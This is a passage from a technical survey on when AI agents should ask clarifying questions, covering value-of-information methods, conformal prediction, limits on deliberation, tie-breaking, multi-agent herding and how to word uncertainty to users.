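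Their method leaves out the possibility that the user will correct the agent after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that includes this possibility when it compares the value of asking with the value of acting. The value of acting includes what the agent would learn from a correction, minus the trouble of giving one.

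In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

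When the simulated users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections was also lower than before. Every other method tested on the same small model needed more. Extra reasoning did not produce this behaviour by itself. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work out its answer rather than to decide whether to ask. Relying on corrections may help less with real users, since Tang and colleagues' participants often rejected a plan without saying what was wrong.

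Tang and colleagues measure the value of a missing fact without using probabilities. For each plan, they find the loss if the fact holds and the loss if it does not, and keep the larger one. The value of the fact is the smallest of these losses across all plans. If one plan is best either way, the value is zero. In one task, an agent blends candy from several syrups. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the expected profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so asking about it has no value. Learning the price of maltose does change the best blend.

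Researchers paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not. Across 43 planning tasks, four leading models were barely better at finding the facts that mattered, uncovering 39–52% of them and 32–41% of the others. When the models had to find the facts themselves, 58–98% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

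The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a ride-scheduling task, learning that each ride had a 25-minute limit was worth nothing to an agent that knew only the records, but 14% to one that knew all the other facts. The value of learning one vehicle's return time fell from 35% to under 1% between the same two conditions. REVOIR and the method from Dong and colleagues calculate the value of only the next question, so with only the records, both would assign zero value to asking about the ride limit. An agent should at least redo the calculation after every answer.

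### Scores that charge for questions

A designer who compares agents by accuracy alone will favour the one that asks about everything. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed price per question from the score, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a price for each question or correction. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, a study of household robots, use a ratio instead:

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

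An agent that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. An agent that asks at every other step and is right 90% of the time also scores 0.60. An agent that asks at every step scores at most 0.50, even if it never makes a mistake.

The ratio is convenient because nobody has to choose a price for asking, but its built-in price ignores the stakes. If every step were a permanent deletion, the agent that never asked would lose £40 per step and the agent that always asked would lose £3, yet the ratio would rank the first higher. Subtracting an explicit price is better when some mistakes cost more than others. Designers should compare agents at several prices, because the best agent can change with the price, as it did in Dong and colleagues' game.

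### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the price with a target success rate. The designer decides how often the right option must be among those the agent keeps under consideration, and a record of past choices supplies the threshold. With a target of 80% and nine past choices, the procedure is:

1. For each past choice, note the confidence the agent gave to the option that people later confirmed as right. Suppose the nine figures are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55%, 40% and 20%.
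2. Subtract each from 100% to get an error score. The scores are 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45, 60 and 80.
3. Add one to the number of past choices, multiply by the target and round up. Here 10 × 0.8 gives 8.
4. Find the eighth-smallest score, which is 60.
5. For a new choice, keep every option with a confidence of at least 100 − 60 = 40%.
6. Act if exactly one option remains. If several remain, ask about those.

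If the agent's confidence is split 55–45 between two drafts, it asks the user which one to use. If the split is 70–30, it acts on the more likely draft. If three files have 48%, 47% and 5%, it asks about the first two and leaves out the third.

The method works because, if the new choice is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-smallest old score, in which case the right option stays in. This is true even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, though poor confidence figures lead to longer lists and more questions. A 95% target needs at least 19 past choices, and a 99% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the agent has to keep every option.

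*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave", which is ambiguous when there are two bowls. A language model proposes four actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here" and uses the model's token probabilities as confidence scores. The robot asks a person whenever more than one action remains. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each past task by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action at any step. The target then applies to the whole task, which is necessary because calibrating each step separately would not calibrate the task as a whole.

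Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo on real robots with a simpler method that adds options to the list until the options' combined confidence reaches a set level. They tuned the simpler method to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

| Task and target | Method | Tasks completed | Steps on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 74% | 58% |
| | Simpler method | 72% | 72% |
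| | Never asks | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen work, 85% | KnowNo | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less for about the same success, but in the food task it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials. In the kitchen it chose the correct action 87% of the time but fell short of its target, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action and the robot sometimes failed to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, the system still met its planning target, but the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%.

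### A guarantee on average

An 80% target applies to the average across all choices, not to each one. Suppose 80 of every 100 choices are easy and 20 are near-ties. If the agent keeps the right option among its candidates for 95% of the easy choices and 20% of the near-ties, it meets the 80% target overall but drops the right option in 16 of the 20 near-ties, which are the choices the method was meant to help with.

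The target also doesn't apply separately to the choices the agent makes alone. If half of its lists contain two options and always include the right one, the agent can be right in only 60% of the other half, where it acts alone, and still reach 80% overall. Designers can reduce both problems by calibrating separately for near-ties or for irreversible actions, if they have enough past cases of each. They also need to recalibrate when the work changes, because the guarantee holds only for choices like those used for calibration.

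A simple probability threshold may catch as many mistakes as a conformal rule. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate exam questions, averaged their stated probabilities, and used a conformal rule to narrow the possible answers. A question went to a person unless exactly one answer remained. All three models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases, and the conformal rule, with a 95% target, flagged 82% of them. Simple thresholds on the top probability caught a comparable share. Unlike those thresholds, the conformal rule also provides a coverage guarantee and a short list of answers for the person to choose from.

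### Adding a third response

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever it decides to do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* drops this assumption by adding "none of the above" to the robot's predicted outcomes. If one workable action remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a person guides the arm by hand and the robot learns from the correction.

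The target was 85%. On ambiguous instructions, asking raised success by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration, and learning from corrections added another 15. With 20 trials per figure, each gain amounts to three trials. The evidence on human effort is more convincing. When the robot had to place a cup in a bin, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they chose when to intervene and 16% when disagreement between copies of the robot's control program triggered the request. In a simulated task, the figures were 6%, 20% and 27%.

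Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking for help based on how often whole tasks fail. They run the robot on practice tasks at each of several thresholds and count the failures. A threshold qualifies only if the robot fails so few times that the count would be unlikely if its true failure rate were the maximum the user accepts. They then choose the qualifying threshold with the fewest requests for help.

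Suppose a designer accepts a 10% failure rate, tests ten thresholds on 100 tasks each and wants to be 90% sure that none qualifies wrongly. Each threshold then has to pass a test at the 1% level. If the true failure rate were 10%, three or fewer failures in 100 would happen by luck less than 1% of the time, so a threshold qualifies with at most three failures. Across three robot models, the method raised average success by 9 to 11 points over robots that never asked, and it met the chosen target in most settings. When a robot asked for help, an expert supplied the correct action, which takes far more work than answering a question about two files.

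### Choosing a rule

| Rule | What it needs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | A confidence figure for each option and one cut-off | The stakes are similar throughout, or there is no record of past choices yet |
| Cost-based threshold | Calibrated confidence and rough costs for a mistake and a question | The stakes differ from one action to the next |
| Conformal set | Dozens or hundreds of similar past choices with confirmed answers | The agent repeats one kind of task and someone has to promise a success rate |

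Ren and colleagues labeled 400 single-step examples in about an hour and a half, so the data for a conformal set can be quick to collect when the task is narrow. But an office agent that does something different every hour may never have suitable data.

Under all three rules, the agent asks before it permanently deletes a draft. With a cut-off of 30 points, the fixed margin also makes it ask before moving a draft to the trash and before choosing between two equivalent rooms. The conformal set from the nine past choices does the same, because every option in these cases has a confidence of at least 40%. Only the cost-based rule lets the agent trash the draft or choose a room without asking. That rule is the best default for a general-purpose agent, with the added requirement that the agent always ask before the most damaging actions, in case the confidence figure is wrong.

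A designer can also combine rules, using a conformal set to discard unlikely options and the costs to decide whether the difference between the remaining options justifies asking the user. The success guarantee then no longer applies, because the agent sometimes acts while two options remain.

### Checking before the first irreversible step

Suppose the manager asks the agent to finish the new proposal, delete the old draft and email the result to the client. A mistake in reading the drafts or writing the new version would waste a few minutes, but deleting the wrong draft would cost £100. Under Chow's rule, an agent that is 55% confident should therefore finish the proposal without asking, but ask before it deletes a draft.

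An earlier check would often interrupt the manager about something the agent would have found in the files anyway, and a later one would be useless. Lin and colleagues warn that agents tend to make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, before any check on the final result can catch them. They argue that an agent should judge at each step whether acting differently now would change the outcome, which is separate from how likely the task is to fail.

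The first irreversible step may be deleting or saving over a file, sending a message, or paying a non-refundable deposit. Designers can mark such actions in the agent's tools so that the check for irreversible actions does not depend on the model recognizing them. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if a fare expires before the user replies, so the agent should account for that loss when deciding whether to ask.

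The check should also include later steps that depend on the same doubt. If "old" has to mean the same thing in two folders, one answer tells the agent what to delete from both. A question that costs £3 then prevents an expected loss of £90, and the agent should not ask it twice.

An agent that shows the person its plan before acting gives them another chance to supply information it failed to ask for. In Tang and colleagues' tests with human participants, 33% of the first plans were unworkable, but only 8% were after up to two rejections and revisions. The agent could still correct the plans because nobody had acted on them yet.

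## Limiting deliberation and breaking ties that do not matter

An agent stalls silently when nothing in its design ends its deliberation. In *Buridan's Principle*, Leslie Lamport argues that no device whose behaviour varies continuously with its input can always settle a near-tie by a deadline.

### Why a choice can always outlast its deadline

Suppose a device must choose between two drafts by a fixed deadline. Let x be the balance of the evidence, from 0 (all of it favours the first draft) to 1 (all of it favours the second). Let f(x) be the device's state at the deadline, where 0 means it has settled on the first draft and 1 means the second.

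1. When the evidence is one-sided the device decides in time, so f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.
2. Assume that f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the evidence makes only a tiny change in the state.
3. As x moves from 0 to 1, f(x) must then pass through every value in between. At one half, for example, the device has settled on neither draft.
4. By continuity again, the device is also undecided for a range of inputs on either side of that point.

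A later deadline may narrow this range, but the same argument applies to every deadline, so the range never disappears. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 1976) gives a similar, general proof. The inputs form a connected set, meaning that any input can be changed gradually into any other. The outputs that count as a decision by the deadline form separate sets. A continuous device cannot map a connected set onto separate ones, so some inputs must leave it undecided at the deadline.

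Adding "ask the manager" as a third response does not eliminate close decisions. Suppose the agent picks the first draft when its confidence in it is above 70%, picks the second when it is below 30%, and asks in between. This replaces the boundary at 50% with boundaries at 30% and 70%, and an agent whose confidence is near 70% has to decide whether it is sure enough not to ask. Lamport gives the example of a driver at a railway crossing who resolves to stop whenever he can't tell whether it is safe to cross, but who still has to decide whether he can tell.

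Adding noise does not keep the donkey from getting stuck either. If a ball lands on a knife edge at random, vibrations are as likely to keep it up as to knock it off. Noise does stop anyone from starving the donkey on purpose, because nobody can predict which starting point will leave it stuck, but it can still get stuck by accident.

Computer engineers met this problem in circuits called arbiters, which have to decide, for example, whether a signal from a keyboard arrived before or after the computer checked for one. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", an undecided arbiter may put out 2.5 volts, which some circuits treat as "no" and others as "yes". Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers solved the problem by giving the arbiter a little more time. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it is still undecided falls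 exponentially over time. If each extra nanosecond cuts the chance to a tenth, nine extra nanoseconds cut it to a billionth.

Another remedy is to make indecision harmless. Lamport describes a driver who is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and must pass it on the left or the right. If the driver keeps up speed, some starting positions lead into the tree. If the driver brakes whenever the car is on course to hit the tree, the car may sit in front of it for a long time, but it never crashes. An agent that deletes nothing until it has settled on a file is similarly safe, because both drafts survive while it decides. At the railway crossing, however, a driver who hesitates on the track gets hit. Similarly, an agent that takes too long to compare flights can miss a cheap fare.

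### How far this applies to a digital agent

Lamport's principle depends on continuity, but most of what happens inside a computer is discrete. Each bit in memory has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer does not read it while it is changing. When a model chooses its next token, the software compares stored numbers and breaks exact ties with a fixed rule. The comparison takes about as long for a near-tie as for an easy choice.

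An agent that reads the same two files forty times is therefore not stuck in Lamport's sense. It makes thousands of quick decisions about tokens, but none of them ends the comparison. Because each decision is quick, a limit of 20 steps guarantees that the comparison ends, as long as ordinary code counts the steps. An instruction in the prompt to stop "if you can't decide" does not ensure this, because the model, like the driver at the crossing, has to judge whether it can decide.

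The principle does apply when a computer receives input from the outside world at arbitrary moments or through a sensor such as a camera. Suppose the agent waits until 5 p.m. for the manager's answer and then archives both drafts. If the answer arrives very close to 5 p.m., a circuit has to register whether the answer or the deadline came first. Modern hardware almost never fails at this, but the program around it can. The designer has to make sure that every part of the program agrees on whether the answer was in time, so that one part does not delete a file while another is archiving it.

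Lamport and Palais also note that if the theory behind a physical device is approximately right, the device must occasionally take much longer than usual, but a proof from an approximate theory can't establish whether it would ever take forever.

### Small differences take many samples to find

A more ordinary reason for long deliberation is that small differences are hard to detect. Suppose the agent samples its own choice repeatedly, as in the counting method described earlier, and wants to know whether it leans one way. After n samples, the 95% margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 0.98/√n. For a lean of size d (0.1 for a 60:40 split), the margin of error shrinks to the size of the lean when

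n = 0.96/d².

The number of samples therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap.

| True split | Samples needed | Time at 2 seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 96 | 3 minutes |
| 55:45 | 384 | 13 minutes |
| 51:49 | 9,604 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Even these numbers give the agent only an even chance of detecting the lean. For an 80% chance it needs about twice as many.

Extra samples also become less useful as the lean shrinks. If the value at stake shrinks in proportion to the lean, a lean one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many samples to detect and is worth a tenth as much, so each sample yields a thousandth of the value. The samples also measure only what the model prefers, which may not be what the manager meant.

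### Long deliberation is evidence of a tie

An agent that has compared two hotels for a long time without finding a clear winner can infer that they are probably about equally good. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, work out how this affects when to stop comparing. In their model, a decision-maker gathers noisy evidence about two options and can stop at any time to take whichever looks better. Each minute spent gathering evidence reduces the final payoff by a fixed amount.

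The answer depends on whether the decision-maker knows the value gap. If it knows that one option is better by a fixed amount but not which one, as with the two drafts, the best policy is to stop at a fixed level of confidence, however long that takes. If the evidence is still balanced after an hour, it has cancelled out, and the decision-maker is as uncertain as it was at the start. It can't conclude that the drafts are interchangeable, because it knows that one is better.

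With the hotels, the size of the gap is unknown as well. Balanced evidence after an hour then suggests a small gap, so there is less to gain from going on. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the decision-maker should stop once the estimated difference between the options exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. They have no exact formula for the threshold, but after a while it is close to

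v²/(2cα²), where v = 1/(1/σ² + t/α²).

Here σ is the initial uncertainty about each option's value, α is the error in an estimate based on one minute of evidence, c is the value lost per minute of deliberation, and t is the number of minutes spent so far. The remaining uncertainty, expressed as a variance, is v.

Suppose σ and α are both £10 and a minute costs 50p. After 9 minutes, v is 10 and the threshold is about £1. After 19 minutes, v is 5 and the threshold is about 25p. If the agent estimates that the first hotel is worth 50p more than the second, it should keep deliberating at 9 minutes but stop and book the first hotel at 19.

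The model also implies that quick choices should be right more often than slow ones, on average, because a large gap between the options is easy to detect early. The same pattern appears in many experiments with people. A long decision time is therefore a useful sign that an agent faces a near-tie, and it does not depend on the agent's own report of its confidence.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the penalty for each extra minute must stay constant. Fudenberg and colleagues show that almost any stopping rule is optimal for some pattern of changing penalties. For example, the threshold could rise if the penalty later fell far enough. Second, each minute must bring new evidence. An agent that rereads the same two files gets none, so it should stop well before the time the formula gives. For the drafts, this second assumption matters more than the fixed confidence level, because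 the folder contains limited evidence, and once the agent has read it all, it can only ask.

### People spend too long on close choices

Spending longer on close choices can be reasonable, because easy choices need little time. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) had people make 27 choices between rewards received at different times. A model in which people allocate their time optimally, spending less when the options differ more in value, explained 54% of the variation in average decision time. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) found that people also decided faster, and made more errors, when their time had more valuable uses.

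In *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, Oud and colleagues (2016) found that people spent too long on choices where the options paid nearly the same, even though they had incentives to spend their time where picking the better option paid most. Participants used their time better when the experimenters cut them off after they had taken too long. This is stronger evidence that people overdeliberate than the correlation reported by Chabris and colleagues, because interrupting people who already used their time well would not help them. These results don't show whether language models make the same mistake, but a limit on deliberation is easy enough to build in anyway.

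### A budget, a fallback and a report

The value of perfect information sets a ceiling on the deliberation budget. For the two rooms on different floors, it was about £2. At 50p a minute, an agent that compares them for more than four minutes loses money even if it learns exactly which room the manager would prefer. Since the agent rarely learns that much from more comparison, a tenth of the ceiling, or 24 seconds, is a more sensible budget. The whole task also needs a limit, because fifty such ties at four minutes each would take more than three hours.

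A workable rule has four parts:

1. Before comparing the options, the agent estimates how much a wrong choice would matter, and the program sets a limit on steps or time accordingly.
2. Ordinary code counts the steps and ends the comparison when they run out. It also ends the comparison early if the last few steps have turned up nothing new.
3. The agent then takes a fallback that the designer chose in advance. If a mistake would be costly, it leaves both options open and asks. If not, it breaks the tie.
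4. It reports that it reached the limit, which options were left and what it did.

For the drafts, the fallback is to leave both files alone, finish the rest of the work and send the question. The manager then knows why there are two drafts in the folder, which would be unclear if the agent had stalled silently. For an expiring fare, a better fallback is to buy the refundable ticket before the deadline.

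Designers should not let the agent extend its own budget. An agent in a near-tie would report at every step that it is nearly done, and whether to grant the extension is another close decision. If extensions are necessary, a fixed rule should allow only one, and only when the last steps found new evidence.

### Ways to break a tie

When neither thinking longer nor asking a question is worthwhile, the agent still has to choose. It has four main ways to break the tie.

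| Method | Works well when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Many agents or many suppliers are involved | The user can't predict the result |
| Follow a fixed default | The user benefits from consistency | The same option wins every time |
| Take the more reversible option | The tie may not be real | Flexibility may cost extra |
| Do both | A second copy is cheap | Somebody has to choose later, or pay for both |

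Choosing at random is fair over many choices and keeps the model's biases from determining the result. But the program has to generate the random number, because telling the model to "pick one at random" brings back the preferences for labels and positions that near-ties expose. Random choices can also look careless to a manager who sees files named in one style on Monday and another on Tuesday.

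A fixed default, such as the lower floor or the style used last time, avoids that. It is Minsky's advice in another form, and it also makes the agent's behaviour easier to test. The danger is that the effects of a default accumulate. If an agent always chooses the alphabetically first of two equally good caterers, the other never gets any work. Lamport points out another limit on deciding in advance. A driver could avoid indecision at the crossing by always waiting for the train, but no driver will wait an hour for it. A default is sensible only when the options are nearly tied, so the agent still has to recognise when they are.

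When seemingly tied options differ in how easily the user can undo them, the best first tie-breaker is to choose the more reversible one, because the agent may be wrong that they are tied. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of two apparently equal hotels is really £60 worse for the manager, for a reason the agent has missed. An agent choosing at random would pick the worse hotel half the time, so the average loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × £60 = £1.50. Free cancellation is then worth up to £1.50 extra, provided the manager would notice the problem in time to cancel.

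An agent that can't decide between two options can sometimes do both, like Lamport's customer who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and has half of each. A coding agent can write two short versions of a function, and a writing agent can offer two subject lines. This works badly when the versions take real effort to compare, because the agent has then handed the user the question it had decided not to ask. It doesn't work at all when the options exclude each other. Doing both can also affect other people, since holding two hotel rooms keeps one of them from somebody else.

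An agent can sensibly break a tie by taking the more reversible option if there is one, otherwise following the user's established habit, and otherwise choosing at random. Doing both is best kept for when producing two versions takes almost no extra effort or resources.

However it breaks ties, the agent should keep a record of each one. The record should include the options and the order in which the model received them, the agent's confidence in each, its estimate of the value gap, the rule that broke the tie, any random number it drew, the time it spent, and how to undo the choice. Most users will never read this, but the designer can use it to find options that the agent wrongly treated as tied. For example, if the agent has chosen between high and low floors at random for 200 room bookings, and the manager has changed a high floor to a low one 30 times and never the reverse, the manager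 prefers low floors.

### Forced picks and permitted ties

Before breaking a tie at random, the agent could require the model to choose. A model that rates two options as equal may still contain information about which is better, and a forced choice can reveal it.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. Separate scoring produced ties in 60% of pairs, and direct comparison in only 4%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a side in 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the true gap was small to 94.1% when it was large.

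In close cases, the model picked the better option 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When the options differ in value by £6, that improvement is worth about £1 on average and takes one extra call. But the model was still wrong in a third of the close cases, which is far too often to rely on its pick when deleting a draft.

The study is weaker support for forced picks than these numbers suggest. The prompt allowed the model to answer "tie", so it was not strictly forced to choose. The 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised the overall results. When the task was to find the best of four answers on a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Breaking a tie also does not necessarily mean picking the better answer. Landesberg tested a correction for answer length that broke many ties and improved the final selections by 2.6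 points on a scale where 100 is perfect selection, but agreement with the reference on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points.

One reason to allow ties is that a forced choice may reflect only how the options are presented. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 compared pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which displayed citations, and preferred the one with citations 86% of the time. This preference disappeared when the model was given stricter instructions to ignore citations and call a tie if the content was equal.

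But the strictest instructions also removed justified preferences. The researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a necessary step in its reasoning. People called only 9% of these pairs a tie. Under fairly strict instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 42% a tie and DeepSeek V4-Flash 33%. People agreed with only 12% of Claude's ties and 15% of DeepSeek's, hardly better than the 9% expected if the models had chosen ties at random. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer 2% of the time. All three models still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so a designer who tested them only on clear cases would have missed the problem.

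A tie can mean that the options are equal, that they differ by less than people can reliably detect, or that the instructions have made the model too reluctant to choose. In a separate set of very close pairs, people called a tie 96% of the time and the models did so about as often, as a well-behaved agent should.

The researchers recovered most of the lost judgments by splitting the work into two calls. The first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and gaps, without the citations, and the second compared the records. The models then picked the better answer in 96.5–100% of the pairs, at five to six times the price. The rewriting may explain some of the improvement, because identifying what an answer leaves out is already part of judging it.

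It makes sense for an agent to have the model name the option it would pick if it had to and, at the same time, state separately whether the choice is close. The agent uses the judgment of closeness to decide whether to ask or check further. If neither is worthwhile, it acts on the option the model named. The agent still needs to swap the order of the options.

### When many agents break the same tie

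An arbitrary choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can cause trouble when thousands do. If a model picks the first-listed of two identical hotels 95% of the time, a thousand copies given the same list will send about 950 guests to the same hotel, even if the copies never communicate.

Interaction between agents makes this worse. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had groups of agents choose between two neutral symbols, such as O and I. Over several rounds, each agent saw the others' choices and chose again. At a low temperature, even a weak initial preference for one symbol grew into almost complete agreement.

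Okawa explains this with a model from the physics of magnets. Let m be the group's average choice, from −1 (everyone picks I) to +1 (everyone picks O), J the pull of the other agents' choices, h each agent's own bias and T the temperature. In a large group, the average in the next round is

tanh[(Jm + h)/T],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. Suppose J is 1, h is 0.05 and the group starts evenly balanced. At a temperature of 0.5, about 55% of the agents pick O in the first round, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 98% by the sixth. At a temperature of 2, the share never gets above about 53%. The change comes when J/T passes 1, because each agent then amplifies the group's lean instead of damping it.

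In the experiments, more randomness and fewer links between agents weakened the effect, as the model predicts. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek in one group, instead of using three copies of the same model, also weakened it. Of the three, DeepSeek conformed to the others most readily.

Which option a group will agree on is hard to predict from how its agents behave individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes groups of 24 agents that had to agree on one word from a pair. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" while groups of GPT and Llama agents converged on "his", although the individual agents had leaned almost identically. Finding a negligible bias in one agent therefore does not show that a group will be unbiased.

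The largest study of this kind, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), examines herding, in which agents follow earlier choices at the expense of their own judgment. Populations of agents from 13 models recommended songs from a list of 48, one agent after another. Only some populations could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. When the counts were visible and the most recommended songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the songs' own appeal did, in all 13 models. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, later choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the early choices and 0.118 with the songs' appeal.

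In a similar experiment with people, popularity drifted back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 populations. The language models showed no consistent drift in either direction. Models that reason before answering herded less, but they did not reliably correct themselves. The comparison is loose because the people listened to real songs, while the models only read lyrics.

None of these experiments tested whether a bias towards the first option on a list can lead a whole population to settle on that option. Hashemi and colleagues found little position bias in most of their models, and Okawa's agents had a bias towards a symbol, not a position. It is still reasonable to infer that this could happen, because order matters most in near-ties, and once the first few agents have picked the top option because of its position, later agents have a reason to copy them. Better models may have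 less of this bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and that long reasoning nearly eliminates it, but the study measured performance on test questions, not choices between equally good options.

If agents compete for something limited, such as rooms, suppliers or server time, the designer should give each one its own random number, show them the options in different orders, and hide the other agents' picks until each has made its own. Using more than one model also helps.

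Sometimes, though, agents need to make the same arbitrary choice. Lamport describes two people who walk towards each other and have to pass on the left or the right. If each picks a side at random, they block each other half the time. Two coding agents that have to agree on a name for a shared file face the same problem, and a fixed default that both know in advance works better than choosing at random.

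## Telling people and other agents about the doubt

When an agent asks about a near-tie, or acts and mentions the alternative, how it words its doubt affects whether people notice a mistake. A poorly targeted warning may help them less than no warning.

### What a useful message contains

When an agent reports a near-tie, it should say which options are still open, what difference between them matters to the person, which way it leans and how strongly, what would settle the question, and what it will do if nobody answers.

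Here is a poor message about the two drafts:

> I'm not completely certain about the old draft. Is it OK to go ahead with the deletion?

Here is a better one:

> I haven't deleted the old draft yet, because two files fit:
>
> A. "Proposal draft (old)" has the matching name, but someone edited it on 12 May.
>
> B. "Proposal draft" has not changed since 3 April.
>
> Each has paragraphs that the other lacks, and I can't undo a deletion. I lean slightly towards deleting A, about 55 to 45. Are you still working from A or B? I'll keep that one and delete the other. If I don't hear from you, I'll keep both and finish the rest of the clean-up.

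The poor message expresses doubt but omits the fact that there are two files. A manager who doesn't know this will probably answer "yes", which gives the agent permission to delete a file but doesn't help it decide which one.

The better message names both files, gives a fact about each that the manager can check, and explains why the choice matters. The drafts may also differ in length and formatting, but the manager only needs to know that each contains unique work and that deletion is permanent.

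The agent gives its lean after the evidence, so the manager sees the dates before the agent's opinion of them. The manager can ignore the lean if they remember which draft is in use. Otherwise, they have the agent's best guess and can see how weak it is.

The agent asks "Which one are you still working from?" because that is what it doesn't know. It spells out the possible replies because a bare "A" would be dangerous, since the agent would not know whether to keep A or delete it.

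The last sentence means the manager can safely leave the message unanswered. "I'll delete A at 5 p.m. unless you object" would also tell the manager what happens next, but the agent would then take silence as agreement, even from a manager who couldn't reply because they were on a plane.

When the agent can act first, the message can be much shorter. If the shared drive has a trash folder, the agent might write: "I moved 'Proposal draft (old)' to the trash. 'Proposal draft' was nearly as good a match, so please check that I picked the right one before the trash empties on 30 June."

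The experiments below test some of these parts separately, but not the whole message.

### Precise descriptions and well-aimed hedges

In the puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues studied, a person tells an AI which piece to place but often can't see what the AI does. The researchers also asked 210 people to read recorded sessions and take the instructor's role, with the target pattern in view. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was to be right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to verify it, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right, so a careful judge should have questioned most of them.

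Each participant saw one of five versions of the AI's messages.

| What people saw | Wrong placements accepted | Correct placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description plus hedges on wrong placements only | 36% | 74% |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own doubt | 50% | 60% |
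| The original message plus a view of the AI's board | 30% | 65% |

With the original message, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all. The AI often repeated the instruction, so if the person asked for "the pink piece", the AI reported placing the pink piece. When the AI gave a precise description, people could compare it with the target and catch many of the errors, even though the AI expressed no doubt.

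Hedging cut people's acceptance of wrong placements to 36%, and they still accepted most of the correct ones. Statistically, they judged placements about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers used the answer key to choose which placements to hedge, hedging about half of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. No real agent could do this, because an agent that knew which placements were wrong would not make them. The 36% is therefore an estimate of what near-perfect targeting could achieve.

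For a more realistic test, the researchers added a hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely enough over the pieces. Of these hedges, 29 fell on wrong placements and 13 on correct ones, so 69% were justified. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, because about 64% of all placements in the experiment were wrong. On these turns, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

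People still took the hedges seriously. They accepted fewer of the wrong placements that were hedged than the group that saw only descriptions did (41% versus 57%), but also far fewer of the correct ones (49% versus 87%). They accepted wrong placements without a hedge slightly more often (62% versus 56%), perhaps because they took the missing warning as reassurance.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weak, because acceptance rates did not differ statistically significantly between this group and the description-only group. Based on the acceptance rates in the table and the share of correct placements, people made the right call about 54% of the time with these hedges and 56% with descriptions alone.

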